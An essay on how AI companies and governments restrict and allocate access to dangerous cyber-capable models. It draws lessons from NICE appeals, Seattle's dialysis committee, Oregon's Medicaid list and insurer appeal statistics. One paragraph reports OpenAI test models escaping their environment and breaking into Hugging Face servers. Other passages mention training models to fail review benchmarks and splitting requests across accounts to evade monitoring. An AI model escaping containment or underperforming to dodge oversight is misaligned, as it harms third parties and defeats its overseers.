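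The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, days after the June executive order, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Anthropic and the government were soon disagreeing about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Without a CAISI report, the public had only Anthropic's word that the government's own testers thought highly of its safeguards.

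In England, a public body may have to explain why it disagrees with a comparable authority. In a later round of the Servier case, the Court of Appeal held that NICE had given no adequate reason for rejecting the company's evidence. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal allows challenge to NICE decision* (2010) reports that the court said NICE must explain itself when it disagrees with a comparable authority, such as the European Medicines Agency. If Anthropic's account is right, a similar rule would have required the Commerce Department to explain why it took a more serious view than CAISI. The department could have done so in general terms, without describing how to get past the safeguards.

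### What companies publish and leave out

Companies publish more of their rules than the government does, but Anthropic has removed its list of factors that could count against an organisation. Publishing that list probably added little risk, because a criminal could lie about their main business whether or not the list mentioned it. Now that it is gone, an honest firm that works mostly for the police may spend days on an application with a poor chance of success.

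AI companies have been surprisingly open about test evidence and failures. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed and what the company planned to change. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy cites these reports as evidence that detailed disclosure is possible soon after a serious incident.

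The example has limits, because OpenAI had to explain an attack on another company, but nothing similar forces it to explain why it refused a clinic access. Companies also choose which test results to publish, and impressive results help sell the model. Still, OpenAI evidently thought it could describe a failure of its safeguards without making a repeat more likely, so it could probably also tell a clinic safely why it refused access.

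Companies publish almost nothing about individual access decisions. An essay from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, warns that refused organisations don't know whether the problem was the risk they posed, their relevance or their connections. Its four authors work for Comcast, a large American internet provider that could benefit from clearer rules on access. But their description fits OpenAI's identity checks, where support staff can't tell failed applicants what went wrong.

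The paper also describes a risk to everyone else. No single AI company knows all the equipment that phone networks, power stations and banks use, so a company that chooses users by itself may leave a whole industry unprotected. If it published its criteria and the sectors it had covered, engineers in the industries it left out could tell it what it had overlooked.

### Would published thresholds help people avoid them?

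The strongest argument for secrecy is that anyone who knows exactly where a limit is can stay just below it. De Mooy describes how this could happen with laws that identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a former US federal rule used 10²⁶. A developer could plan a training run that ends slightly below the limit, or train a smaller model and then improve it with further training that adds little to the total.

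A published benchmark could be even easier to cheat, because a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail those questions while keeping the underlying skill. Publishing how a company monitors its users would also help attackers. If they learned that the company investigates any account that asks for ten exploits in a day, they could open several accounts and ask for nine on each.

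These reasons justify hiding the test but not what it measures. Schools publish a syllabus and keep the exam questions secret. A government could likewise announce that it reviews any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep secret which networks it uses for testing. If a developer then made its model genuinely worse at such attacks to avoid review, it would have removed the danger the review was meant to find.

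People can exploit a published threshold most easily when it measures something only loosely related to the danger, such as computing power. NICE's limit on cost per QALY has mixed effects for a similar reason. A company whose drug is slightly too expensive can cut the price, which is good for the health service. But a company that would have charged less can raise its price to the limit.

#### Export controls

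Governments have regulated other dual-use technologies for decades without keeping the whole system secret. De Mooy points out that US export rules include public thresholds for characteristics such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware. A company can use these thresholds to work out whether a rule applies to its product, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified.

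People work around public thresholds. After the United States set performance limits in 2022 for AI chips sold to China, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits in 2023. Regulators therefore have to keep updating a public threshold, and someone may exploit the old one until they do. This delay matters more for AI models, which improve faster than chips, so De Mooy proposes using a public threshold only as a first screen. Officials would also test for dangerous capabilities and would have the authority to update the criteria.

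Export controls are a better model for publishing rules than for publishing decisions. FOIA Advisor describes a court ruling that allowed the government to withhold export-control records under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce used the same law in June to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic, which it did in a letter to the company without first publishing a threshold for AI models. Anthropic therefore could not check in advance whether Fable 5 was too capable to release abroad, whereas a maker of encryption software could look up the key length at which controls applied.

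#### Vulnerability disclosure

Cybersecurity has public rules for disclosing software flaws, but the flaws themselves stay secret while they are most dangerous. Aspen Digital recalls that researchers who found flaws sometimes published them at once, while some vendors denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. From the late 1980s, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University and others like it developed what is now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets time to repair it, and the details are published later. These rules have become an international standard.

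This is roughly how AISLE handled the flaws in OpenEMR. Anyone can learn how such a process works without learning how to break into a medical records system. The Aspen paper calls for the same approach to early access to AI models, with public criteria for eligibility and a public way to apply. It argues that the rules for disclosure sped up security work, because researchers no longer feared punishment for reporting a flaw and vendors had time to fix it. It gives no figures, but the industry's long use of the rules suggests that publishing them did not help attackers much.

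Secrecy in vulnerability disclosure is meant to be temporary, and some secrets about AI access could be temporary too. A company could explain how someone got past its safeguards once it had blocked the method. It could name its early partners once the model was available to everyone, since an attacker would then gain little by stealing their passwords. But there may never be a safe time to publish methods for detecting impostors, because a company may rely on the same ones for years.

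## Which reasons count, and who weighs them

Suppose an AI company denies two hospitals access and gives each an honest reason. It tells the first that anyone who stole a single password could get into the hospital's network, and the second that a rival hospital spends more on the company's products. Both explanations meet the publicity condition, but a hospital might accept only the one about passwords. Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition is meant to rule out reasons like the one about spending.

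### How much the relevance condition excludes

Daniels and Sabin give examples of reasons they think everyone should accept. A panel that advised the Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers asked whether a new treatment had regulatory approval and whether the evidence was good enough to judge its effects. It also asked whether the treatment improved patients' health, did at least as well as existing alternatives, and worked outside research settings. An AI company could adapt some of these questions by asking whether the restricted model would do more for an applicant than a public one, and whether the applicant's ordinary staff could get that benefit.

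Few people would object to criteria like these, but critics doubt that the relevance condition can settle harder cases. According to Daniels's summary, Rid worries that the condition is unclear and adds little. Friedman (2008), in *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness*, objects to simplifying a debate by disallowing certain kinds of reasons. People who disagree about a decision often also disagree about which reasons are admissible. A US official may think that American companies should protect Americans first, while a French hospital may argue that nationality is irrelevant. If a committee excludes national loyalty as irrelevant, it takes the hospital's side before hearing the argument.

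Friedman would let people offer reasons of every kind and judge each on merits such as consistency and plausibility, with much more public involvement throughout. A company that wanted to favour its best customers could say so openly, but this wouldn't necessarily help its case, because higher payments are a poor reason to leave a hospital exposed. To save time on individual applications, a company could hold this debate when it writes its rules and let reviewers use only the reasons that were judged sound.

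Badano has nearly the opposite worry, that the condition allows too many reasons, and gives the breast cancer drug Herceptin as an example. In 2005, newspapers and patient groups in England campaigned for the health service to give it to women with early-stage cancer, before European regulators had the data to judge whether it was safe for them. One local health authority refused to pay for this unlicensed use, then reversed its decision after the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, met its staff. An authority that funded a drug to please a minister would not admit it, but could say that the severity of the disease now seemed to outweigh the uncertainty. Badano accepts that publishing reasons and allowing appeals would make this harder, but doesn't think these measures would be enough.

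Badano's tentative remedy is to ask for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, not merely recognise as relevant. Since somebody always loses, decision-makers would compare the people affected in pairs and choose the option most acceptable to whoever likes it least. Suppose the choice is between a hospital where an attack could kill a few patients and a payment app whose failure would inconvenience ten million people. Adding up the harms might favour the app, but comparing people in pairs favours the hospital because no app user stands to lose as much as a patient who might die.

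This method is harder to apply when the harms are uncertain. Suppose an attack on the hospital would give each of 500 patients a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, while an attack on a widely used program would give each of ten million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If decision-makers compare individual risks, they will protect the hospital, because each patient's risk is a thousand times higher. But the expected number of deaths is 0.5 from the attack on the hospital and 10 from the attack on the program. Most access decisions involve small risks spread over many people, so a company has to add them up at least some of the time.

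### The Seattle dialysis committee

In the early 1960s a centre in Seattle had the first machines that could keep people with failed kidneys alive for years, but room for about ten patients. Doctors first rejected candidates who were medically unsuitable. A committee of seven anonymous volunteers then chose among the rest. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon, according to Alexander (1962), whose article in *Life* magazine made the committee famous.

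The doctors told the members that there were no guidelines. The members drew up their own list of factors, which included age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential". They gave none of these a fixed weight.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. They had to choose two of five candidates. One candidate, a small businessman, was active in his church, which impressed the surgeon as a sign of moral strength. The housewife agreed that it would help him keep to the demanding treatment, and the lawyer added that it would also help him endure a lingering death. Members also discussed whether a widow with three children could find a new husband more easily than one with six. They chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander concluded that having many children and no money improved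 a candidate's chances.

Some of the factors were relevant to the treatment, since a patient who couldn't keep to the strict diet might die anyway and would have taken someone else's place. But committee members went beyond this legitimate concern and judged patients' character in general, using churchgoing and family size as evidence. According to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*, a 1967 law review article by David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier complained that the committee measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that wide discretion might have been justified while the treatment was experimental, but not afterwards. AI companies could defend wide discretion over the first Mythos partners in April 2026 in the same way, though that excuse was already much weaker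 by the autumn.

The members were conscientious, and several of them disliked the task. The state official said they had been deciding "on a virtually intuitive basis" and wanted a social worker and other professionals to gather better information. At their first meeting, they had seriously discussed drawing straws. A lottery among medically suitable candidates would have wasted no places and spared the members from ranking people's lives. AI companies could also use a lottery when more applicants pass every test than there are places, instead of inventing reasons to prefer some of them.

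Other bodies have since tried to exclude social worth. The network that allocates donated organs in the United States does so partly because it considers a person's worth a matter of opinion. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* argues, however, that some accounts of social worth could be as objective as medical criteria. Even so, a patient has little reason to trust strangers to apply those accounts fairly.

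*Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness* describes written guidelines that clinicians in South Africa's Western Cape have used to ration dialysis. Kidney patients, laypeople, lawyers, ethicists and social workers helped draft them. The guidelines put patients in three categories, mainly by how well they would probably do after a transplant, because the service couldn't afford to keep people on dialysis indefinitely. Social factors still carry some weight, but patients can find out what those factors are and appeal.

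### Oregon's first list

Oregon relied at first on a formula instead of a committee's intuitions. It wanted to extend Medicaid from people below 58% of the federal poverty line to everyone below the line, and to fund this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings and ran a telephone survey to learn how people valued different states of health, according to *Priority setting in health care*. It used the answers in a scale that scored each patient's quality of life with and without treatment.

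The first list ranked treatments by their cost per unit of benefit. In simplified form, the formula was:

priority score = cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

A lower score meant a higher place on the list. If capping a tooth costs $40 and improves quality of life by a tenth for four years, its score is 40 ÷ (0.1 × 4) = 100. If an operation for appendicitis costs $6,000 and gives the patient another 50 healthy years, its score is 6,000 ÷ 50 = 120. The tooth cap ranks higher, even though the appendicitis patient would die without surgery. These figures are invented, but Oregon's list had similar oddities, including the possibility that the state would cover tooth caps but not emergency appendicitis surgery.

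The arithmetic is correct. For the price of one operation the state could cap 150 teeth, which would add 60 healthy years on this scale, compared with 50 for the operation. People objected because they didn't think any number of slightly better teeth makes up for letting someone die. The survey had asked people how bad various conditions were, and the formula then treated small benefits to many people as if they could add up to outweigh a life.

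After a public outcry, the commission abandoned the method and instead sorted treatments into broad categories of importance. Cost no longer directly determined a treatment's rank. Commissioners then moved individual treatments "by hand" where the order still seemed wrong, and the state began reviewing the list every two years.

The hand adjustments relied again on the intuition that Badano distrusts. But when commissioners start from a published ranking, people can see which treatments they moved and ask why. Oregon's residents could reject the first list because they could read it, while patients in Seattle never learned how the committee had compared them with others. An AI company could similarly score applicants by a published method and require reviewers to explain in writing any departure from the score.

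### Reasons for granting or refusing access to AI

An organisation that applies for access to a dangerous model, such as a hospital, could also be harmed by others who get access. The hospital therefore has reason to want AI companies to turn away dishonest and careless applicants, and it can accept such a rule even when the rule counts against its own application. It has no similar reason to accept a rule that favours a company's friends.

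#### Danger and need

Risk of misuse is the easiest criterion to defend, provided the AI company judges the applicant's own conduct. A firm could accept being refused because it hadn't proved it was a real business, or because it wanted to test systems without their owner's permission. It would have more trouble accepting a refusal based on firms of its size or in its industry being riskier on average, because it can't control what other firms do. If the AI company has to rely on such averages, it should at least let applicants show that they are exceptions.

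The harm an attack on the applicant could do to the public is also clearly relevant. Aspen Digital proposes basing eligibility on the danger to national security, the economy or public safety, and would add organisations whose technology makes them unusually well placed to find important flaws. Counting the people who depend on an organisation isn't the same as judging its social worth in the Seattle sense, because those people have their own claims to protection. A small clinic could accept an AI company giving access first to the maker of the clinic's records software, since the clinic would benefit too. It could reasonably object if the company counted only users and ignored how badly each might suffer.

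Defenders that patch slowly, such as hospitals, may need early access more than faster ones, even though their slowness seems to count against them when ability to act on findings is a criterion. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months and will need two more weeks to use it. A browser maker needs one month to find and fix its flaws, and a hospital needs eight.

| | Exposed with early access | Exposed if it waits six months | Exposure avoided |
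|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | None | Half a month | Half a month |
| Hospital | 1.5 months | 7.5 months | Six months |

The browser maker may still deserve priority because far more people use its product. But a company that refuses the hospital merely for being slow has misunderstood what the hospital would gain. The hospital's case fails if it will never fix the flaws, since a list of them would then be useless to it and an attacker could steal the list. The company should therefore ask whether an applicant has a realistic plan to repair the flaws it finds or to shield the systems it can't repair. A hospital without such a plan could accept a refusal, especially if the company said what was missing.

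#### Security and reputation

An applicant's security controls directly affect the chance of a leak, and the applicant can usually improve them. A hospital without secure logins could accept being told "not yet" if the company said which controls it needed to add. But controls cost money, so this criterion can favor wealthier applicants. The company can reduce that problem by offering poorer applicants a more limited service, such as code scanning.

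Track record is useful evidence of competence and honesty, but it favours people who have already had opportunities. A firm with early access to a model can find more flaws and get public credit for them, which strengthens its next application, while an equally skilled newcomer falls further behind with each release. Reviewers should therefore accept other evidence, such as a supervised test. Reviewers can also mistake a well-written application for a good record. In Seattle, patients' own doctors wrote up their cases, and Alexander asked how the committee could avoid favouring patients whose doctors wrote well. A small hospital that writes its own application has the same disadvantage when it competes with a bank that has a compliance department.

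#### Nationality and democracy

The US directive of 12 June used nationality as its test, but nationality covers several different reasons. Granting access is more dangerous if a government could force the applicant to hand that access over, whatever its staff's nationality. A firm in such a country might accept a refusal on those grounds, though it could ask whether the company applied the same test to American firms. A refusal based on citizenship is much harder to justify to an individual engineer.

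A government may also want to serve its own residents first. The Seattle committee took only residents of Washington state, since their taxes had helped pay for the research. A member admitted that this was arbitrary, and the rule eliminated the first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. This tax argument is weaker for models that private companies developed and sell around the world. Putting residents first may also be bad for security. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a former adviser to two US presidents, says that the United States damages its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure lacks the best defensive tools.

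Some writers have proposed that companies consider a country's democratic standing when granting access, so that they don't help a ruler seize or keep power. This is a good reason to be careful about giving access to a government, which could use the model against its critics, but a poor reason to refuse a hospital, whose patients may have had no chance to vote the government out. A company would also have to decide which disputed governments to recognise and when an ally had stopped being democratic enough. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and a company's staff have no authority to settle the question for everyone else. If democratic standing is to count, a public body should decide how, and should distinguish a country's security services from its clinics.

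#### Customers and money

Existing customers can be safer to admit, because a company knows who they are and has seen how they use its models. An applicant refused for not being a customer could accept that the company needed this evidence, but not that buying its products was the only way to provide it. Aspen Digital also warns that giving powerful tools to only some firms in an industry gives them a commercial advantage. A bank could then lose customers to a rival only because the rival had signed a contract with the AI company first.

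Ability to pay affects whether a company can afford to serve someone, but it doesn't show who most needs protection. Seattle's dialysis patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, Sanford reports, and one film about the centre showed a town raising the money for a young milkman with pancake breakfasts and bake sales. A price that covers the cost of computing is easier to accept than an auction, particularly if small defenders can get credits. Free access helps a poor hospital only if someone also pays to fix the flaws it uncovers.

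The Seattle lawyer raised a harder version of this problem when he asked what the committee should do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place. Everyone might benefit from accepting, but the other members wouldn't agree to it. An AI company could argue that fees from large customers pay for free access for clinics. A clinic that was refused access might accept this if the company published the arrangement and the fees created more places. But if the number of places is fixed, the customer has bought one that would have gone to somebody else.

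### Does restriction help defenders?

A company that refuses someone access because of the risk assumes that restricting the model hurts attackers more than it hurts defenders. Many security professionals doubt this. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two days after the directive of 12 June, 54 of them, including executives of security companies, asked the US government to lift it. They argued that any good coding assistant has to recognise insecure code, and that rival American and Chinese models could do so too. They wrote that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while their adversaries advanced. They also wanted future risk assessments to be open and scientific.

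Some signatories sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in access, but they also work with the systems at risk. Their letter is stronger evidence against the June ban than against restriction in general. The ban led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone, so someone who supports giving vetted defenders a head start could consistently have signed the letter.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants companies to make advanced cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring users and responding quickly to abuse. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so he expects AI to help them less than it helps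 defenders. He also thinks attackers will avoid closely watched services and use open-weight models, which he estimates are only a few months behind closed ones.

Supporters of restriction reply that equal access would still favor attackers, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to find many flaws, repair them and get users to install the repairs. Supporters also worry about attackers who are unskilled today. Saxe is probably right that an expert team can get into most networks, but there are few such teams, and a model that does the expert's work could give many more criminals the same ability. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a lack of skill or something else, such as the fear of prison, now limits the number of serious attacks.

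Both sides can cite Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Stokel-Walker reports that its engineers used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier, weaker model had helped them find 22 security-sensitive bugs for Firefox 148. Supporters can argue that the head start worked, because Mozilla repaired the browser before most people could use the model, while critics can point to the same results as evidence of what excluded defenders are missing. We can't tell from these counts how many of the 271 flaws an attacker would have found or used.

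Saxe also observes that AI has been able to help with scams for years without causing a crisis, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But finding new software flaws is a different skill from writing convincing emails, and when he wrote on 1 July, companies had mostly kept their strongest hacking models from the public. The lack of a crisis could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the restrictions were working.

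Better evidence would include how quickly organisations with early access repaired the flaws they found, and whether attacks on everyone else increased once comparable models became public. For now, a refused defender could accept that a short head start is reasonable. But the same reasoning supports admitting as many genuine defenders as possible before attackers catch up, so the company still has to explain why it can't admit this one.

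### Who should weigh the reasons

Even people who agree on the relevant reasons will weigh them differently. Engineers can estimate how likely a leak is, but that doesn't settle how to weigh a small risk to millions of people against a larger risk to a few hundred patients. *Who decides who goes first* makes a related point about health care, that how fair a decision is can depend on who sets the criteria.

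The Seattle committee shows that appointing laypeople isn't enough. Its members were meant to represent society at large, but six of the seven were men, most had professional or official jobs, and none was a kidney patient. In Ontario, the public had no part in decisions about how to reduce waiting times for treatment. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* concluded that nobody could therefore know whether the experts had chosen and applied reasons as the public would have, and judged that the scheme only partly met the relevance condition.

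Lay members sit alongside doctors and economists on the NICE committees that judge treatments. From 2002 NICE also had a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, who heard evidence and debated general questions, such as how much a patient's age or the severity of an illness should count. They advised on values and did not decide about individual drugs. The same division of work would suit AI access, because citizens could discuss how to weigh patients' lives against financial losses without seeing an exploit or an applicant's network plans. However, NICE did not have to follow the council's advice.

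#### The empowerment condition

People can be included in a decision process and still have little influence. Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005), in *Priority setting in hospitals*, studied a Toronto hospital whose executives had designed its planning process to include a broad range of senior and middle-level clinical and administrative leaders. They found three differences in power that limited how inclusive the process was in practice. They proposed adding a fifth condition to Daniels and Sabin's framework, the empowerment condition, which requires efforts to minimise differences in power and to give people effective opportunities to take part.

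The participants at this one hospital were all managers or clinical leaders. The problem is likely to be worse between a volunteer programmer and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Challenges to fair decision-making processes in the context of health care services*, a study from Tanzania, stresses training so that people without power can contribute meaningfully. In AI, this could mean paying participants for their time, explaining the technical evidence in plain language, and giving them an expert who doesn't work for the company. Daniels and Sabin could reply that fair-minded deliberation already requires people to listen to each other, but a separate condition makes someone responsible for checking whether they can.

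#### Hearing from people outside the room

The Aspen Digital essay suggests using bodies that already bring government and industry together, such as the councils that coordinate security within each sector. These bodies could start work quickly and know a lot about infrastructure. They may also favour large companies, which can spare staff to attend more easily than a ten-person security firm can. The essay's four authors all work for Comcast, and two of them have co-chaired committees of the communications council.

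Small firms could instead elect a few representatives and share the cost. Foundations could nominate people to represent open-source maintainers, but the Linux Foundation was itself an early Glasswing partner, so maintainers of projects outside such foundations would need their own places. These maintainers would probably ask questions that a large vendor wouldn't, such as who will fix hundreds of reported flaws in a program that one volunteer maintains at weekends.

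The companies and the officials who influence them are based in the United States, where people in other countries have no vote. Many countries have emergency response teams for computer attacks, and an international forum, FIRST, already brings such teams together. These teams could advise on a proposed rule by identifying which of their countries' hospitals and power companies it would leave exposed. Their governments might use that role to seek access for their spies, so advising on the rules shouldn't come with access to the model.

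People who bear the risk but aren't applying for access are the hardest to organise. A company or government could choose some of them by lot, as courts choose jurors, and include people from countries that host none of the leading AI companies. It could ask them to weigh realistic cases, such as the cloud provider against the hospital, and publish their answers along with its reasons for any departure from them. Oregon's experience suggests showing them the decisions their answers would produce before anyone adopts a rule based on those answers.

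Some people who claim to speak for the public will not be independent. Badano notes that patient groups and drug companies often want the same thing, and the Herceptin campaign showed how powerful they can be together. Security vendors could likewise help hospitals lobby for access to the vendors' own tools, so participants should disclose who pays them.

Companies could also copy one of the better features of the Seattle process. Its members knew the patients by number, not by name, which made it harder to favour a friend. An AI company can't vet an anonymous applicant, but one team could verify each applicant's identity and security, and another could compare the needs of those who passed, without seeing their names or what they spend with the company. Some applicants would still be easy to recognise, such as the operator of a national payment system, but the second team would have to choose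 between two hospitals of similar size based on the reasons in their files.

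## Appeals, revision and expiry

Even reviewers who weigh the right reasons will refuse some genuine defenders, and a correct refusal may become wrong within months. Suppose a company has refused a hospital access to a model. If the hospital thinks the company misread its file, it needs an appeal, in which someone reviews that decision under the existing rule. If it thinks the rule itself is bad, perhaps because it counts slow patching against hospitals, it needs the company to reconsider the rule, which would help every hospital in the same position. The hospital might also accept the rule and the decision but think the reason for them has passed because attackers now have a comparable model. An expiry date would end the restriction at that point without anyone having to complain.

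Daniels and Sabin's revision and appeals condition doesn't mention expiry, probably because a health service's shortage of money rarely ends on a predictable date. A head start over attackers is temporary, and people can estimate roughly when it will end.

### Challenging a rule at NICE

An appeal to NICE is in effect a challenge to a rule, because NICE's guidance on a drug applies to every patient with the condition. Organisations that took part in the appraisal, such as the manufacturer, doctors' associations and patient groups, can appeal within 15 working days after NICE issues its final draft. NICE's *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* lists the permitted grounds: that NICE failed to act fairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence submitted. Appellants cannot argue the whole case again, so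 a manufacturer can't win just by persuading the panel that it would have weighed the evidence differently.

One of NICE's non-executive directors first screens out arguments that fall outside these grounds. A panel of five then hears the rest. According to NICE's *Who considers the appeal?*, four of the five are independent of NICE and none helped to develop the guidance. The panel includes representatives of patients, the health service and the drug industry. The industry representative can be a senior executive (NICE's *Appeal panel membership* lists a vice president of Johnson & Johnson), but members must declare their interests. The public and the press can watch the hearings.

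Organisations appealed against only 30 of the 416 pieces of guidance that NICE published between March 2019 and March 2024 (about 7%), according to NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*. In 23 of the 30 cases, NICE had decided against recommending the treatment.

Those who do appeal have a reasonable chance of success. *When the Outcome of an Appraisal Is Not NICE* (O'Day, Campbell and Meyer, 2017) examined 75 appeal decisions since 2000 and found that panels had upheld 44% on at least one ground. Appellants complained more often about NICE's use of evidence than about unfairness, but panels were most likely to uphold complaints about unfairness. *A Review of the Outcomes of NICE Health Technology Appraisal Appeals* (Illingworth, Ruane and Tallentire, 2020) found a higher rate for the decade from 2010, when panels upheld 21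 of the 36 appeals they considered. NICE rejected seven more without a hearing and three others were cancelled, so 46% of all appeals filed succeeded.

Winning an appeal doesn't by itself get the drug approved. The guidance normally goes back to the committee that wrote it, which can reach the same conclusion through a fairer process. NICE ended up recommending the drug in six of the 11 reappraisals that Illingworth and colleagues could follow to a result.

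The process is also slow by the standards of AI. An organisation has three weeks to file, and NICE aims to hold the hearing within eight weeks of that (NICE's *The oral appeal process*). NICE's *After the appeal* allows three more weeks for the panel's decision, three for NICE's executives to review it and two to publish it. That makes 19 weeks before the committee starts to reconsider.

Since June 2025, NICE has required anyone who wants to appeal against a favourable recommendation to give notice within five working days. If nobody does, it can publish two weeks sooner. It kept the full 15 days for appeals against refusals. AI companies could also set a shorter deadline for appeals against approvals, since waiting after an approval delays a defender's access and few people will object to one.

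Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's help page offers outsiders any way to contest a rule. A hospital association that thought a company had misjudged how quickly hospitals patch could write to the company, but the company would not have to reply. Under a process like NICE's, the association could argue that the rule was unreasonable given the evidence, and a panel could send it back for the company to rewrite. Panel members from other AI companies might be tempted to hinder a rival, so an AI version would probably need fewer industry members than NICE has, or members from firms that don't build models.

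### Appeals against insurers

An American patient whose insurer refuses a treatment can appeal as an individual. The best figures on these appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public coverage that Americans mainly get from age 65. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before giving a treatment.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest full set of numbers in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

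Newer figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), cover only the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2025 these insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed. They didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the share of refusals that patients appealed is unknown. The fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change, because the two sets of figures cover different insurers and requests.

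#### What the reversals don't prove

In the 2024 figures, patients appealed about 115 of every 1,000 refusals, and insurers reversed about 93. That is four in five of the refusals appealed, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be very different, because nobody looked again at the other 885. Assuming every reversal fixed a mistake, the share would be 9% if all 885 were correct and 98% if all were mistakes. We can't work out the true share from appeal statistics alone.

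The true figure could even be below 9%. Some reversals happen when a doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, which the insurer may have been right to refuse. Doctors also presumably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the refusals they challenge aren't typical of the rest.

A small number of appeals doesn't show that patients were satisfied. Some will have accepted the refusal or found another treatment, but others will have given up because they were ill or didn't know how to appeal. Kaiser patients appealed against 1.6% of refusals in 2024 and CVS patients against 19.9%, but it seems unlikely that CVS's refusals were wrong twelve times as often.

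To find out how many refusals are mistaken, someone has to check a random sample of them. The US health department's inspector general did this with 250 prior authorisation refusals issued by 15 large insurers during one week of June 2019. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and should probably have been approved. That is far below 80%, but if the same rate had applied in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests that year. They reversed only about 380,000 refusals on appeal, so at least 150,000 mistakes would have stood, even if every reversal had corrected one.

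The audit also found causes of the refusals that appeals would have addressed only one patient at a time. Some insurers had added their own requirements, such as an x-ray before a more advanced scan. Others claimed documents were missing when the patient's records were already sufficient. The inspector general recommended new guidance and better checks, and the last of these changes was complete in July 2025, six years after the refusals in the sample.

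AI companies could learn about their mistakes much faster if someone outside the review team rechecked a random sample of refusals every month. They should also publish appeals and reversals, but the sample would cover people who never complained, such as a volunteer programmer.

#### Who reviews the reviewer

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans run by private insurers and plans bought through the US federal marketplace have no such step. Medicaid insurers reversed only 47% of the refusals that people appealed in 2025, and marketplace insurers only 43%. According to KFF, the inspector general's office has suggested that insurers may examine an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will see the case next.

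The schemes serve different people and cover different treatments, so outside review may not explain the whole gap. Outside review is still promising for AI companies, because a reviewer could improve many decisions while hearing only the few cases the company has refused twice.

### What a refused applicant can do

Anthropic tells applicants its decision by email, or asks them for more information. This request may be the most useful protection in the process, because it lets an applicant fix a gap before a refusal. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it. After a refusal, Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Anthropic doesn't promise reasons, an appeal or a different reviewer on its help page. It may also narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that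 violates its policies.

OpenAI lets individuals who fail verification try again only if the verification system offers another attempt, and they may not know what to change because OpenAI doesn't explain the checks. It gives more help to members whose security settings or plan no longer qualify. It notifies them which requirement they no longer meet, and its website shows what to fix, but they have to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in. OpenAI therefore explains decisions based on mechanical rules, such as when someone has removed a security key, but not decisions that involve judgement, even though refused applicants need an explanation more when judgement is involved.

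Members of OpenAI's programme can also contact support if the safeguards block a clearly defensive request. This is a kind of appeal, but against a single blocked request rather than a refusal of access.

The one real advantage of reapplying over appealing is speed. An applicant for Anthropic's Defense Access must wait seven days before reapplying, and would have a second decision in nine days if the answer came within the two-day target. This works well for a clinic that forgot to attach a certificate, but badly for one whose certificate was right and was misread by the reviewer, because that clinic would be sending the same file to the same team under the same rule, without knowing what went wrong.

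A company could fix much of this cheaply. It could give each refused applicant one of a dozen standard reasons, such as "we could not confirm that you own these systems", and let them reply once, to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's conclusion. This would give impostors another chance to fool a reviewer, but they can already reapply every week.

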